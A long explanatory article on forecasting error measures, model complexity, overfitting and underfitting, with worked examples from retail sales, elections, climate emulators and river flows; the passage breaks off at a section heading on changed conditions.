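# Model complexity, overfitting and the preference for simple methods in forecasting

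## Forecasts, their errors and what makes a model complex

Forecasting from past data means finding a regularity in the data and extending it forward. For example, a shop owner might use three years of monthly sales to forecast the next twelve months, or an investor might use decades of stock returns to forecast next month's. The forecaster picks a model, which is a rule with some adjustable numbers (parameters), and sets those numbers so that the rule fits the record. Adding parameters allows a closer fit but does not guarantee better forecasts, because the model may fit accidents that will not recur. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it can make a model forecast worse than a simpler one that missed the accidents. Overfitting is the main reason many forecasters prefer simple methods. That preference has serious critics, especially since researchers found that some models with far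 more parameters than observations predict well.

Much of the dispute turns on two words, "error" and "complex", that different people use differently.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

A time series is a sequence of measurements in date order. The horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches, such as twelve months. To judge a method, the forecaster splits the series at some date. The forecaster sets the model's parameters using the values from before the split, which are called the training data and cover the fitting period. The forecaster holds back the values from after the split, which cover the test period, and later compares them with the forecasts.

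A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. In-sample error is a model's error on the training data, which is the data the forecaster used to fit it. Out-of-sample error is its error on data not used to fit or choose it, which in forecasting means later data. A model overfits when it fits accidental features of the training data, so that its in-sample error falls while its out-of-sample error rises.

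The data used to test a model should not also be used to choose it. If someone fits twenty models, scores them all on the test period and reports the best score, that score is too flattering, because the winner may have been lucky on those dates. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes the usual division of the data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set for the final evaluation.

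A list of errors needs to be summarized in one number. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, so a single error of 10 adds as much to the MSE as a hundred errors of 1. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, and it gives large errors less weight than MSE does. Neither allows comparison across series, because an average error of 50 is very large for a shop that sells 60 lamps a month and trivial for one that sells 60,000.

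Percentage errors look like the obvious repair, but they involve dividing by the actual value and so break down when that value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried the measures then in use on three ordinary series, among them monthly stock returns for Disney and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. Most of the measures came out infinite or undefined somewhere. Their own proposal, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), survived on all three. It compares the forecast's errors with those of a very crude forecast, the naive one, which repeats the last value:

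MASE = average of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the test period ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the fitting period

Here yₜ is the actual value at date t and ŷₜ is its forecast. For a series without a seasonal pattern, m is 1 and the denominator is the average change from one date to the next. For monthly data with a yearly pattern, m is 12 and it is the average change from the same month a year earlier.

Take a fitting period of four numbers: 10, 12, 11, 14. The changes are 2, 1 and 3 in size, so the bottom line is 2. Suppose a model forecasts 16 and 15 for the next two dates and the actual values turn out to be 15 and 13. The errors are 1 and 2 in size, their average is 1.5, and the MASE is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. (The MSE is (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5.)

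MASE divides a model's mean absolute error in the test period by the naive method's in the fitting period, so a score of 0.75 does not mean the model was a quarter better than the naive forecast in the test period. The naive forecast made at the same cut would have been 14 for both dates, with errors of 1 and 1 and a MASE of 0.5, which is better than the model's score. The naive errors used for scaling come from forecasts one date (or one season) ahead, while the model's errors come from a later and perhaps calmer period, and often from forecasts several steps ahead. Hyndman and Koehler explain that a MASE of 2 means out-of-sample errors about twice as large as the naive method's in-sample one-step errors. Checking whether a model beats the naive forecast requires scoring the naive forecast on the test period as well.

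The denominator of MASE can also be unreliable. With two years of monthly data and m = 12, it averages only twelve differences. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared forecasting methods on thousands of artificial series. For series of that length from one seasonal process, the denominator's standard deviation across series was a third of its mean. The paper therefore gives little weight to the absolute level of MASE in that case and relies on ratios between methods on the same series.

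The choice between squared and absolute errors can reverse a ranking. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated demand for a slow-moving product with no sales in about 70% of periods. Forecasting zero for every date gave the lowest MASE of the methods they tried, 0.67 to 0.72 depending on the length of the series, against 0.92 to 0.98 for the average of past demand. With squared errors in place of absolute ones, and a square root at the end, the average did better, with 0.69 to 0.74 against 0.79 to 0.83 for the zeros. The ranking changes because the mean minimises squared error, while absolute error is minimised by the median, which is zero or close to it for such a product. A shop that ordered stock by the absolute measure would therefore have empty shelves.

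### The methods in outline

The simplest forecasts serve as baselines that more complex methods have to beat. The naive forecast repeats the last value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season ago, so next July gets last July's figure. The historical average is the mean of everything in the fitting period. Each suits a different kind of series. As the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains, the naive forecast is the best possible one for a random walk, a series whose changes are pure noise. On a strongly seasonal series, the naive forecast always lags behind, while the historical average averages out the seasonal pattern and is too low in the high season.

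Exponential smoothing sits between the naive forecast and the average. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, an encyclopaedic review of the field, call it one of the workhorses of business forecasting. In its simplest form the new forecast is a blend of the latest value and the previous forecast:

next forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

With α = 0.3, the latest value gets a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. With α = 1, the method is the naive forecast. Extended versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own smoothing parameter. Software often chooses among the versions automatically, a procedure called AutoETS (for error, trend and seasonality).

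ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. An ARIMA forecast is a weighted combination of past values, and the software estimates the weights from the series. In the simplest case, next month's forecast distance from the long-run average is a fixed fraction of this month's distance. If the average is 100, the fraction is 0.7 and the latest value is 110, the next forecasts are 107 and 104.9, and later ones continue towards 100. Fuller versions add terms for recent forecast errors (the moving-average part) and model the changes in the series instead of its levels (the integrated part). AutoARIMA is a program that searches through combinations of these terms and keeps the one that scores best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises each added parameter.

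Regression uses other variables to forecast y. The model is y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + error, where the x's might be price, advertising and a marker for holidays, β₀ is the intercept, and the other β's are the coefficients. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the β's that minimise the sum of squared in-sample errors. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that a good fit does not guarantee good forecasts, because the share of variation a regression explains in-sample goes up as the forecaster adds variables, including useless ones.

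A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function, so it can represent curved and interacting relationships that nobody specified in advance. Its parameters are the weights, which often number in the thousands or millions. A time-series foundation model is a large neural network pre-trained on many series, which users can apply to new series without further training. TimesFM-3, which Google Research released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million parameters, and its training data contain more than a trillion time points, some of them synthetic. The model splits the past values supplied by the user into patches of 32 points and returns nine quantiles for each future date. The middle quantile is the point forecast.

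### Four meanings of "complex"

In arguments over simple and complex methods, "complex" may refer to the number of parameters, the effective degrees of freedom, how hard the method is for users to understand, or the cost of running and maintaining it. An argument that applies to one of these may not apply to another. The concern about overfitting, for example, is about how closely a model can follow its data, which has little to do with whether a manager can explain the model and nothing to do with what it costs to run.

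The number of parameters is easy to count and is a fair guide to the complexity of an ordinary regression. A regression on 15 predictors has 16 numbers to estimate, including the intercept. Researchers also put the parameter count on the horizontal axis when they plot "double descent", the second fall in out-of-sample error that some models show as they grow past the size at which they fit their training data perfectly. The count is ambiguous for a model like TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, none of which change when a user feeds in a sales series. The count is 330 million if it includes every parameter in the model, but zero if it includes only those estimated from that series.

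The count also goes wrong when something holds the parameters back. Regularisation is a penalty that pulls a model's coefficients towards zero and so limits how closely it can follow the data. In ridge regression the penalty falls on the squares of the coefficients. With p predictors, the method picks the β's that minimise

average squared in-sample error + z × (β₁² + β₂² + … + βₚ²)

where z, which the forecaster chooses, sets the strength of the penalty. The intercept β₀ escapes it. At z = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As z grows the coefficients shrink, and in the limit only the intercept is left, so that the forecast is the historical average.

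Somewhere between those ends the model has many parameters but little freedom. Effective degrees of freedom measure that freedom by how strongly the model's fitted values respond to the data. One way to calculate them is to raise one observation by one unit, refit the model and note how far the fitted value at that date moves, then repeat this for every date and add up the movements. The total is 1 for the historical average of 50 observations, because each fitted value moves by 1/50, and 50 for a model that passes through every observation, because each fitted value moves by the full unit. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gives the general definition, which also covers methods with a less regular response, as the sum of the covariances between each observation and its fitted value, divided by the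 variance of the noise. For ordinary least squares, the effective degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients, provided that no predictor is a combination of the others.

For ridge regression there is a short formula. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, write it as

effective degrees of freedom = d₁²/(d₁² + z) + d₂²/(d₂² + z) + … + dₚ²/(dₚ² + z) + 1

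The d²'s are the eigenvalues of the predictors' covariance matrix. Any set of predictors can be re-expressed as the same number of uncorrelated combinations, and each d² is the variance of one combination. The penalty shrinks the least-squares fit along that combination to a fraction d²/(d² + z) of its original size. The 1 at the end is the intercept's contribution, and *Designing for Prediction*, another 2026 paper, proves that it is exactly 1 for any predictors, however correlated, and for any penalty.

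For three predictors with d² equal to 4, 1 and 0.25, and with z = 1, the fractions are 4/5 = 0.8, 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. They add up to 1.5, so with the intercept the model has 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, instead of the 4 it would have without the penalty. The penalty cuts most from the combination that varies least, leaving a fifth of its fit, compared with four-fifths for the one that varies most. Forecasters usually want this, because past data give little evidence about the effect of a combination that hardly varied.

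Guo and colleagues use the formula to argue against measuring complexity by counting parameters. A model with 1,000 predictors and a penalty of one billion has about 1 effective degree of freedom. Even if every d² were as large as 1, each fraction would be about a billionth, and all thousand would add up to about a millionth. A model with 15 predictors and no penalty has 16 effective degrees of freedom. The first model is more than sixty times as complex as the second by parameter count, but it responds to the data almost exactly as the historical average does.

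The total also has a ceiling when predictors outnumber observations. Sixty months of data, measured from their averages, can vary in at most 59 independent directions, however many predictors there are, and all the other d²'s are zero and add nothing to the sum. No fraction exceeds 1, so with the intercept the total cannot exceed 60, the number of observations. Guo and colleagues give the total as the number of predictors plus 1 when the penalty shrinks to nothing, but that is right only while the predictors are fewer than the observations. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) states the same bound for ridge models in general. Without a separate intercept, the total cannot exceed the smaller of the number of observations and the number of predictors.

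The measure has two weaknesses. The first is that statisticians use more than one version of it for penalised models. *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter in ridge regression* (2012) sets out three, which agree when there is no penalty and differ when there is one. In the example above they give 1.93, 2.5 and 3.07 with the intercept included, and the version that gives 2.5 is the one commonly used. The second weakness, which Patil and colleagues stress, is more serious. Every model that fits its training data perfectly gets the same score, the number of observations. Because the classical measure uses only the points in the training data, it cannot distinguish a model that runs smoothly between them from one that swings wildly and forecasts far worse. Patil and colleagues propose a version based on prediction error at new points.

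In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, a review of studies that compare the two kinds of method, Green and Armstrong (2015) define simple forecasting as "processes that are understandable to forecast users". Users must be able to understand the method, how the model represents prior knowledge, how its parts relate to one another, and how the forecast bears on the decision. Green and Armstrong state that complexity in this sense does not depend on the number of variables or the effort that went into building the model. They test whether a method is simple by asking users to explain it, and they provide a questionnaire for doing so.

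In the 1970s, Armstrong and two fellow consultants interviewed analysts at a large firm that had paid a vendor a high price for a model of how advertising affected its market share. None of the analysts could explain how the model worked, although the vendor had run courses on it.

This definition accounts for whether people understand a method, which a formula cannot do. An awkward consequence is that the same method is simple in a company that employs statisticians and complex in one that doesn't. The definition also doesn't directly address overfitting, since a method that everyone understands can still have too many adjustable numbers.

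Computing time is the most concrete of the four, and it does not line up with the others either. Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on the same 200 seasonal series of 96 observations each. Seasonal naive took 2.8 milliseconds per series, AutoETS 107 and AutoARIMA 2,370, each on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 25 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card and 47 on an ordinary processor, after a few seconds to load. On the processor, TimesFM-3, with 330 million parameters, was thus about fifty times as fast as AutoARIMA, with only a handful. TimesFM-3 could use twelve threads there, but even if all twelve are counted, it needed only about a quarter of AutoARIMA's computing time. AutoARIMA is slow because it fits many candidate models to each series before keeping one.

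Those timings leave out the pre-training, which Google paid for, and they cover only part of what it takes to run and maintain a model. TimesFM-3 takes up about 1.3 gigabytes of memory regardless of the number of series. Its licence forbids commercial use, so a business cannot use it however accurate it is. When an ARIMA forecast goes wrong, an analyst can look at the coefficients and the pattern of past errors, but with TimesFM-3, Ebrahim and colleagues write, "there is nothing to inspect".

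A forecasting method can also be easy to understand but expensive to use. Green and Armstrong describe how econometricians before the 1970s used expert knowledge and earlier research to decide which variables to include in a model, the direction of each variable's effect and its rough size. This procedure is simple to explain but takes a lot of experts' time. Running a complex statistical method on a large database costs little, but hardly anyone can explain the result.

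The 1,000-predictor ridge model perhaps best illustrates the confusion over what makes a model complex. Guo and colleagues generate its predictors by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of ordinary financial variables. It has 1,001 parameters, but under a penalty of a billion its effective degrees of freedom are about 1. Its forecasts are then almost the same as the historical average, which is very easy to compute. Yet few of the people who might rely on those forecasts could explain how the model produced them. Whether the model is simple therefore depends on the definition used, and the answer under each definition is correct.

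*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) proposes one general measure to replace the separate ones used for different kinds of model. It is based on a model's features, the quantities that the model computes from each input before weighting them. If two different inputs produce nearly parallel lists of features, the model has to treat them nearly alike. If the lists are at right angles, the prediction at one input does not restrict the prediction at the other. The measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature lists of two randomly drawn inputs. It is 0 for a model that can only produce a constant and approaches 1 for a completely flexible one. Allerbo and Schön prove that it rises with the degree of a polynomial and the number of splits in a decision tree, and falls as a nearest-neighbour method averages over more neighbours,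 so it agrees with the measures already used for each of those families. It also takes little computation, unlike effective degrees of freedom in a large neural network.

However, Allerbo and Schön's measure covers the range of functions a model could produce, which they distinguish from the complexity of the one function that fitting selects. For example, a flexible model yields a flat line when all its coefficients are zero. Ridge regularisation changes the coefficients but not the features, so by their measure the 1,000-predictor model is just as complex with a penalty of a billion as with no penalty.

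## How fitting noise makes forecasts worse

Even a forecast as simple as the historical average overfits slightly. Suppose a shop sells 100 lamps in a typical month, with random variation around that level. The owner doesn't know the true level but has four months of sales: 104, 98, 107 and 95. Their average is 101. The monthly sales differ from 101 by 3, 3, 6 and 6, which gives a mean squared error of 22.5. They differ from the true level of 100 by 4, 2, 7 and 5, which gives a mean squared error of 23.5. The average therefore fits these four months better than the true level does. But later sales will still vary around 100, so a forecast of 101 will have an expected squared error 1 higher than a forecast of 100.

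Fitting the model moved the forecast by one lamp towards the random variation in those four months. This reduced the in-sample error and raised the expected out-of-sample error by the same amount. A model with more parameters can fit the noise in more ways at once.

### Noise, bias and variance

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write each outcome as y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the true average outcome for given inputs x, and ε is noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of a forecast then splits into three parts:

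expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

The first part, σ², comes from the noise in the new outcome, which no method can forecast. The other two describe how the forecasts would behave if history ran many times with the same f but fresh noise, and the model were refitted each time. Bias is the difference between the average of those forecasts and f(x). Variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their average.

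The lamp shop's four-month average has no bias and a variance of σ²/4. If the owner ignored the data and always forecast 105, the forecast would have a bias of 5 and no variance. If σ is 12, the average adds 144/4 = 36 to the expected squared error from noise, while the fixed guess adds 5² = 25, so the fixed guess is the better forecast despite its bias. With eight months of data, the average adds only 144/8 = 18 and is the better forecast.

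### The gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error

For ordinary least squares, there is an exact formula for the error that variance adds to forecasts. It applies to a regression with p coefficients, counting the intercept, fitted to n observations. The derivation assumes that the model contains every relevant predictor in the right form, so it has no bias. It also assumes that the noise terms have mean zero, share the same variance σ² and are uncorrelated with one another. Finally, it assumes that the predictor values are fixed, that no predictor is a linear combination of the others, and that the new outcomes occur at the same predictor values as the old ones.

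The squares of the n noise terms add up to nσ² on average. Least squares divides this noise into a part that its coefficients can reproduce and a remainder that they can't. A list of n numbers can vary in n independent directions, and p coefficients can reproduce p of them. The noise has an expected square of σ² in each direction, so the fit absorbs pσ² and leaves (n − p)σ² as in-sample error. Dividing by n gives

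expected in-sample error = σ²(1 − p/n)

A new set of outcomes brings new noise, with variance σ². The old noise that the fit absorbed is still in the forecasts, where it is now pure error, adding pσ²/n on average:

expected error on new outcomes = σ²(1 + p/n)

With σ = 10 and 48 months of data, a regression with 12 coefficients has an expected mean squared error of 75 in-sample and 125 on new outcomes. With 24 coefficients, the figures are 50 and 150. With 48 coefficients, the model passes through every point, so the in-sample error is zero, but the expected error on new outcomes is 200, twice the unavoidable noise variance. In all three cases, the gap between the two errors is 2σ²p/n.

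Patil and colleagues give the general version of this result, which they attribute to the statistician Bradley Efron. For any fitting method, the gap at the same inputs is 2σ²/n times the effective degrees of freedom. A forecaster can therefore estimate the gap and add it to the in-sample error, which is the idea behind AIC and similar penalties.

Next month's prices and advertising will usually differ from any month in the record, so the assumption of identical inputs is too optimistic. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares, new inputs from the same distribution cannot lower the expected error. Patil and colleagues give the expected error as σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) when the inputs follow a normal distribution and the model has no intercept. In the example with 48 months, the expected error is then 134 instead of 125 for 12 coefficients, 204 instead of 150 for 24, and 427 instead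 of 175 for 36. With heavy ridge penalties, however, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the variance can be smaller at new inputs than at the old ones.

Time series break the assumptions in another way, because their past values often serve as the predictors. Ledolter and Abraham (1981), in *Parsimony and Its Importance in Time Series Forecasting*, derived an approximate variance for the one-step forecast error of models with unnecessary parameters. They also simulated a first-order moving-average series, in which each value depends on the current random shock and the previous one. Fitting it with a long autoregression, a weighted sum of past values, made the forecasts less accurate.

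Someone might choose the long autoregression because it can closely imitate a moving-average series. If the previous shock has a weight of 0.8, the autoregression needs weights of 0.8, −0.64, 0.51, −0.41 and so on. With ten terms and the best possible weights, its error variance would be only 0.3% above the minimum. But the forecaster has to estimate those weights. The usual approximation for the error variance is again σ²(1 + p/n), so with 50 observations, estimating ten weights adds about 20%. The moving-average model has one weight to estimate, which adds about 2%.

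### When to leave out a real effect

So far the extra parameters have been useless or redundant. But a forecaster may also do better by leaving out a predictor that really affects the outcome. Suppose the candidate has a mean of zero, a variance of 1, a true coefficient β and no correlation with the predictors already in the model. Leaving it out makes each forecast miss by β times the predictor's value, which adds β² to the expected squared error. Putting it in means estimating β, and the estimate has a variance of σ²/n, which adds σ²/n to the error. The predictor therefore improves the forecasts only if

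β² > σ²/n

Let σ = 10, β = 1 and n = 48. Leaving the predictor out adds 1 to the expected forecast error, and estimating its coefficient adds 100/48, or about 2.08. Including this true predictor therefore raises the expected forecast error by about 1.08. It also lowers the expected in-sample error by about 3.08, because the regression fits both the real effect, which accounts for 1, and noise, which accounts for the other 2.08. A forecaster who looked only at the fit would see a clear improvement. The two additions to forecast error are equal at n = 100. At n = 200, estimation adds only 0.5, so including the predictor lowers the expected forecast error by 0.5.

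The rule depends on the true β, which the forecaster doesn't know. Substituting the estimate biases the rule towards including the predictor, because the squared estimate averages β² + σ²/n. In the example, this average is 3.08, about three times the true β². If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate passes the threshold in about 42% of samples of 48, even though including the predictor makes forecasts worse on average at that sample size.

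In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) states that omitting q predictors improves the forecasts when qσ² is larger than the sum of squares of the part of their combined effect that the remaining predictors can't reproduce. This favours omission when the data are noisy, the omitted coefficients are small, the sample is small or the omitted variables hardly vary. High correlation between the predictors also favours omission, because the remaining predictors can then reproduce most of the effect of the omitted ones. If the predictor in the example had a correlation of 0.9 with another already in the model, it would need more than 526 observations to be worth adding, instead of 100.

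A forecaster can also include only part of an effect by multiplying the estimated coefficient by a fraction c. This adds (1 − c)²β² to the expected squared error through bias and c²σ²/n through variance. In the example with 48 observations, the best fraction is about 0.32, which adds a total of 0.68, compared with 1 for leaving the predictor out and 2.08 for using the full estimate. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients in a similar way, although the best penalty again depends on the unknown β and σ.

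Kolassa (2016), in *Simplicity in forecasting*, simulated a case that many retailers face. He generated 10,000 monthly series, each with 12 months of history and 12 later months to forecast. Every series had a level of 140, noise with a standard deviation of 30, and a seasonal pattern that rose from 0 in January to 16 in June and July and fell back to 0 in December. The correct model used the true shape of the pattern and estimated the level and the strength of the seasonality. The simple model left out seasonality and forecast every month as the average of the first 12. The correct model had the lower in-sample error, but its forecast error was never lower than the simple model's in any of the later months, and it was noticeably higher in January, June, July and December.

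The threshold explains both findings. The seasonal pattern has a variance of about 30 over the year, so ignoring it adds about 30 to the expected squared error, while estimating its strength from 12 observations adds 900/12 = 75. The total is 1,005 for the simple model and 1,050 for the correct one. The difference is concentrated in the months furthest from the yearly average, where a mistake about the strength of the seasonality matters most. With two years of history, the estimation would add 37.5 and the simple model would still forecast better, but with three years it would add 25 and the correct model would forecast better.

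Using the correct model increases the error only slightly here, by about 2% after taking square roots. But Kolassa gave that model a big advantage by supplying the shape of the seasonality. A forecaster who had to estimate all 12 monthly levels from one year would repeat last year's figures, as the seasonal naive method does, with an expected squared error of 1,800. Kolassa suggests regularisation, or estimating the seasonal pattern from the total of many products, where the noise largely averages out.

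How much data the true model needs to forecast best depends on its size and on the noise. In one simulation in *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), the true model was among the candidates but did not forecast best with 100 or 500 observations, only with 2,000 and 3,000. *Competing Models* (2019) describes a contest between people who believe in different sets of explanatory variables. The winner is whoever expects the smallest prediction error after seeing the data. With one observation, the winner has a small, wrong model. As the data accumulate, progressively larger models that are still wrong win, and the true model wins more often once the sample is large.

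### Equal weights

By the same arithmetic, a regression that doesn't estimate separate weights can forecast better than one that does. An equal-weights model puts all the predictors on a common scale, reverses some if necessary so that higher values always point to the same outcome, and adds them up. It then estimates only one slope, the effect of the total. The model is biased whenever the true weights differ, but it has less variance.

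Suppose three uncorrelated predictors of a governing party's vote share have true coefficients of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 percentage points, each predictor has a variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Treating all three coefficients as 2 adds 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the expected squared forecast error. Estimating them separately requires two more slopes than estimating one shared coefficient, and with data from 16 elections this adds 2 × 9/16, or about 1.1. Equal weights therefore forecast better on average. Separate weights would need data from more than 36 elections to do better, which for US presidential elections means about 140 years.

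Correlation between the predictors strengthens the case for simple methods. If two economic indicators nearly always move together, forecasters can estimate their joint effect from the data but can hardly tell how to divide it between them, so the separate estimates vary widely from sample to sample. The division also matters little to the forecast as long as the indicators keep moving together.

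Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, compared equal weights with regression weights in nine published models for forecasting US presidential elections. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, equal weights gave a lower error for six of the nine models, and the average error fell by 5%. Graefe then put all 27 variables from the nine models into one equal-weights model, which missed the final vote shares by 1.3 percentage points on average. That error was 48% below that of the typical regression model and 29% below that of the most accurate one.

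The 27-variable model has more information as well as simpler weights, so its result can't be credited to the weights alone. Ordinary regression could not have used that information, because there were too few elections to estimate 27 separate slopes. The test also covers only ten elections, and the researchers who picked the variables had already seen many of them, which may make the combined model look more accurate than it is.

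Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?*, ran a wider test on 18 election models from nine countries. The typical model had three predictors and data from 16 elections, or about five observations per predictor. They forecast each election with a model fitted to all the others. Equal weights lowered the error for 15 models, left it unchanged for one and raised it for two, with a median reduction of 10%. For one of those two, a Portuguese model, the error rose by 82%. That model had the closest in-sample fit of the 18, which suggests low noise, and low noise makes separate weights easier to estimate accurately. Low noise can't be the whole explanation, because a Turkish model with the same number of elections and nearly as close a fit gained from equal weights.

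Graefe and colleagues also tried shrinking all the coefficients towards zero. Shrinking by 10% or 20% reduced the median error by only 3%, and shrinking by half raised it by 20%. The political scientists who built these models had reasons to expect each variable to matter, so zero was a poor value to shrink towards. Equal weights were closer to the true weights in most cases, so shrinking towards them introduced less bias.

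### Climate emulators and natural variability

In the examples so far, forecasters could reduce estimation error only by waiting for more data. Climate modelers can generate more data by simulating the same period again. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) used such repeated runs to find out why a very simple method was outperforming a very large neural network.

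A full climate model can take weeks on a supercomputer to simulate one emissions pathway, a scenario for future emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. An emulator is a fast statistical model that predicts what the climate model would produce. Researchers compare emulators on a benchmark called ClimateBench, which supplies 753 simulated years for training and tests the emulators on the years 2080 to 2100 of a pathway left out of the training data. The emulators' predictions are compared with the average of three climate model runs that start from slightly different conditions, so the test measures agreement with the climate model, not with the future climate.

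The simple method, linear pattern scaling, first fits a straight line that predicts global temperature from the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. It then fits a separate line for each cell on the map to predict local temperature or rainfall from global temperature. With 13,824 cells and two numbers per cell, the method has 27,648 parameters. The network, ClimaX, has 108 million, and researchers had been citing it as the best emulator on the benchmark.

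Lütjens and colleagues found that the linear method predicted the local pattern better for three of the four variables:

| Variable | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Daily temperature range | 8.02 | 6.69 |

The figures are normalised errors, so lower is better. The benchmark also scores global averages and a combination of the local and global errors. Each of the two methods did better on six of the 12 scores.

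The temperature result was not very surprising, since local temperature rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions. The rainfall result was harder to explain, because rainfall responds nonlinearly to emissions, which should favor a flexible network. The researchers suspected natural variability. The climate fluctuates over years and decades even when emissions don't change, as with El Niño and La Niña, and these fluctuations differ from run to run. Averaging three runs still leaves much of this variation in the data. A network flexible enough to fit a slow fluctuation, which a straight line can't do, may learn it as an effect of emissions and then predict it for a pathway where it won't occur.

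To test this, they used a different climate model that had 50 runs per pathway. They averaged a random selection of the runs, trained both kinds of emulator on that average, and measured the errors against the average of all 50. They repeated this for selections of different sizes, with 20 random draws for each size. Because the runs fluctuate independently, averaging 50 instead of three cuts the variance of the noise by a factor of almost 17.

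For rainfall, the linear method was more accurate with three runs, the two methods were equally accurate with about six, and the network was more accurate with more than that. With all 50 runs, the network's local error was 0.0748 millimetres a day, about 5% lower than the linear method's 0.0785. The network was more accurate on rainfall in some draws of three runs, so the ranking on a benchmark with three runs depends partly on chance. For temperature, the linear method was more accurate however many runs the researchers supplied. With 50 runs, its error was 0.099°C, against 0.135°C for the network.

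The researchers then built an artificial climate with a known response to emissions, which allowed them to calculate bias and variance separately. With two runs, most of the network's error was variance. The linear method had little variance, but its bias did not shrink as they added runs. The network's variance did shrink, and from about three runs the network had a lower error than the linear method. The network had overfitted the slow fluctuations even though the researchers had used a separate validation set and standard regularisation.

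This is good evidence that natural variability can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't prove that variability caused ClimaX's defeat. The network in the 50-run experiment was much smaller, with 485,000 parameters, and nobody retrained ClimaX on the larger set of runs. The researchers also stopped training the smaller network when its error on the test data stopped improving, which gave it some advantage on the test. Its narrow win on rainfall is therefore less certain than its defeat on temperature.

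The linear method also has limits. Its only input is carbon dioxide, while ClimaX also receives data on methane, sulphur dioxide and soot. Airborne particles strongly affect the daily temperature range, the one variable on which the linear method did worse in the local comparison. Ferrari says in MIT News' *Simpler models can outperform deep learning at climate prediction* that the method doesn't predict variability or extreme weather.

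### When a model is too simple

A model underfits when it misses a regularity and the omission adds more error than estimating the regularity would have. Bias then adds the same amount to both formulas, so the expected in-sample error becomes σ²(1 − p/n) + bias² and the expected error on new outcomes becomes σ²(1 + p/n) + bias².

The next table applies them to σ = 10 and n = 48, with six uncorrelated predictors of variance 1. The forecaster starts with only an intercept and adds the predictors in order of their true coefficients.

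| Coefficient of the added predictor | Parameters | In-sample error | Error on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 137.2 | 141.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 110.1 | 118.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 99.0 | 111.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 92.9 | 109.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 89.8 | 110.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 87.5 | 112.5 |
| 0 | 7 | 85.4 | 114.6 |

The in-sample error falls at every step, while the forecast error falls until the model has four parameters and then rises. In this example underfitting does far more damage than overfitting. The forecast error is about 32 higher than the best model's when only the intercept is used, and 5 higher when all six predictors are used. More data would not fix the intercept-only model, because its bias of 39 would stay the same, whereas the error added by estimating each coefficient would shrink towards zero. Doubling the seasonal swings in Kolassa's simulation would reverse his result, since ignoring them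 would then add about 120 to the error and estimating their strength would still add 75.

McLeod (1993), in *Parsimony, Model Adequacy and Periodic Correlation in Time Series Forecasting*, describes a comparison of models for the monthly flow of 30 rivers, each with 37 to 64 years of records. The researchers held back the last three years and forecast them one month ahead. The best forecasts came from a model with a separate autoregression for each month of the year, using only as many past values as an adequate fit required. A second version searched all 4,096 combinations of the previous 12 months' flows for each month of the year and chose among them using AIC or a similar criterion. It always selected more parameters, and its forecasts were very poor by comparison.

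A standard seasonal model, with only a few coefficients, also forecast badly. It assumed that each month's flow depends on the previous month's in the same way all year, but in these rivers the dependence changes with the season. The winning model was therefore larger than the standard one but smaller than the one the automatic search produced.

McLeod shows that a forecaster can detect this kind of underfitting before making any forecasts, by looking for a pattern in the in-sample errors. The standard model for the Saugeen River in Canada passed all the usual checks. McLeod then tested whether the correlation between successive errors changed with the month. The test statistic was 59.6, and any value above 21 is significant at the 5% level. McLeod used the same test on four economic series from Wisconsin and found the problem in two of them, food products and fabricated metals.

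## Why a good fit to the past can fail when conditions change

A model can also forecast badly because it learned a real pattern that later changed. Suppose the lamp shop's monthly sales vary around 100, again with a standard deviation of 12, until the furniture store next door closes and the level drops to 80. An owner who forecasts the average of n months from before the closure has an expected squared error of

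144 + 144/n + 400

The first two terms are the noise and the estimation error, as before, and 400 is the square of the 20-lamp drop. The total is 580 with four months of history and 544.4 with 400 months, because the extra data remove almost all of the overfitting but don't reduce the error caused by the closure.

Holding back data doesn't help with the closure either. If the owner tests the forecast on later months that still precede the closure, the test will reveal any overfitting, but those months contain no sign of the coming drop in level.

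### Kinds of changed conditions

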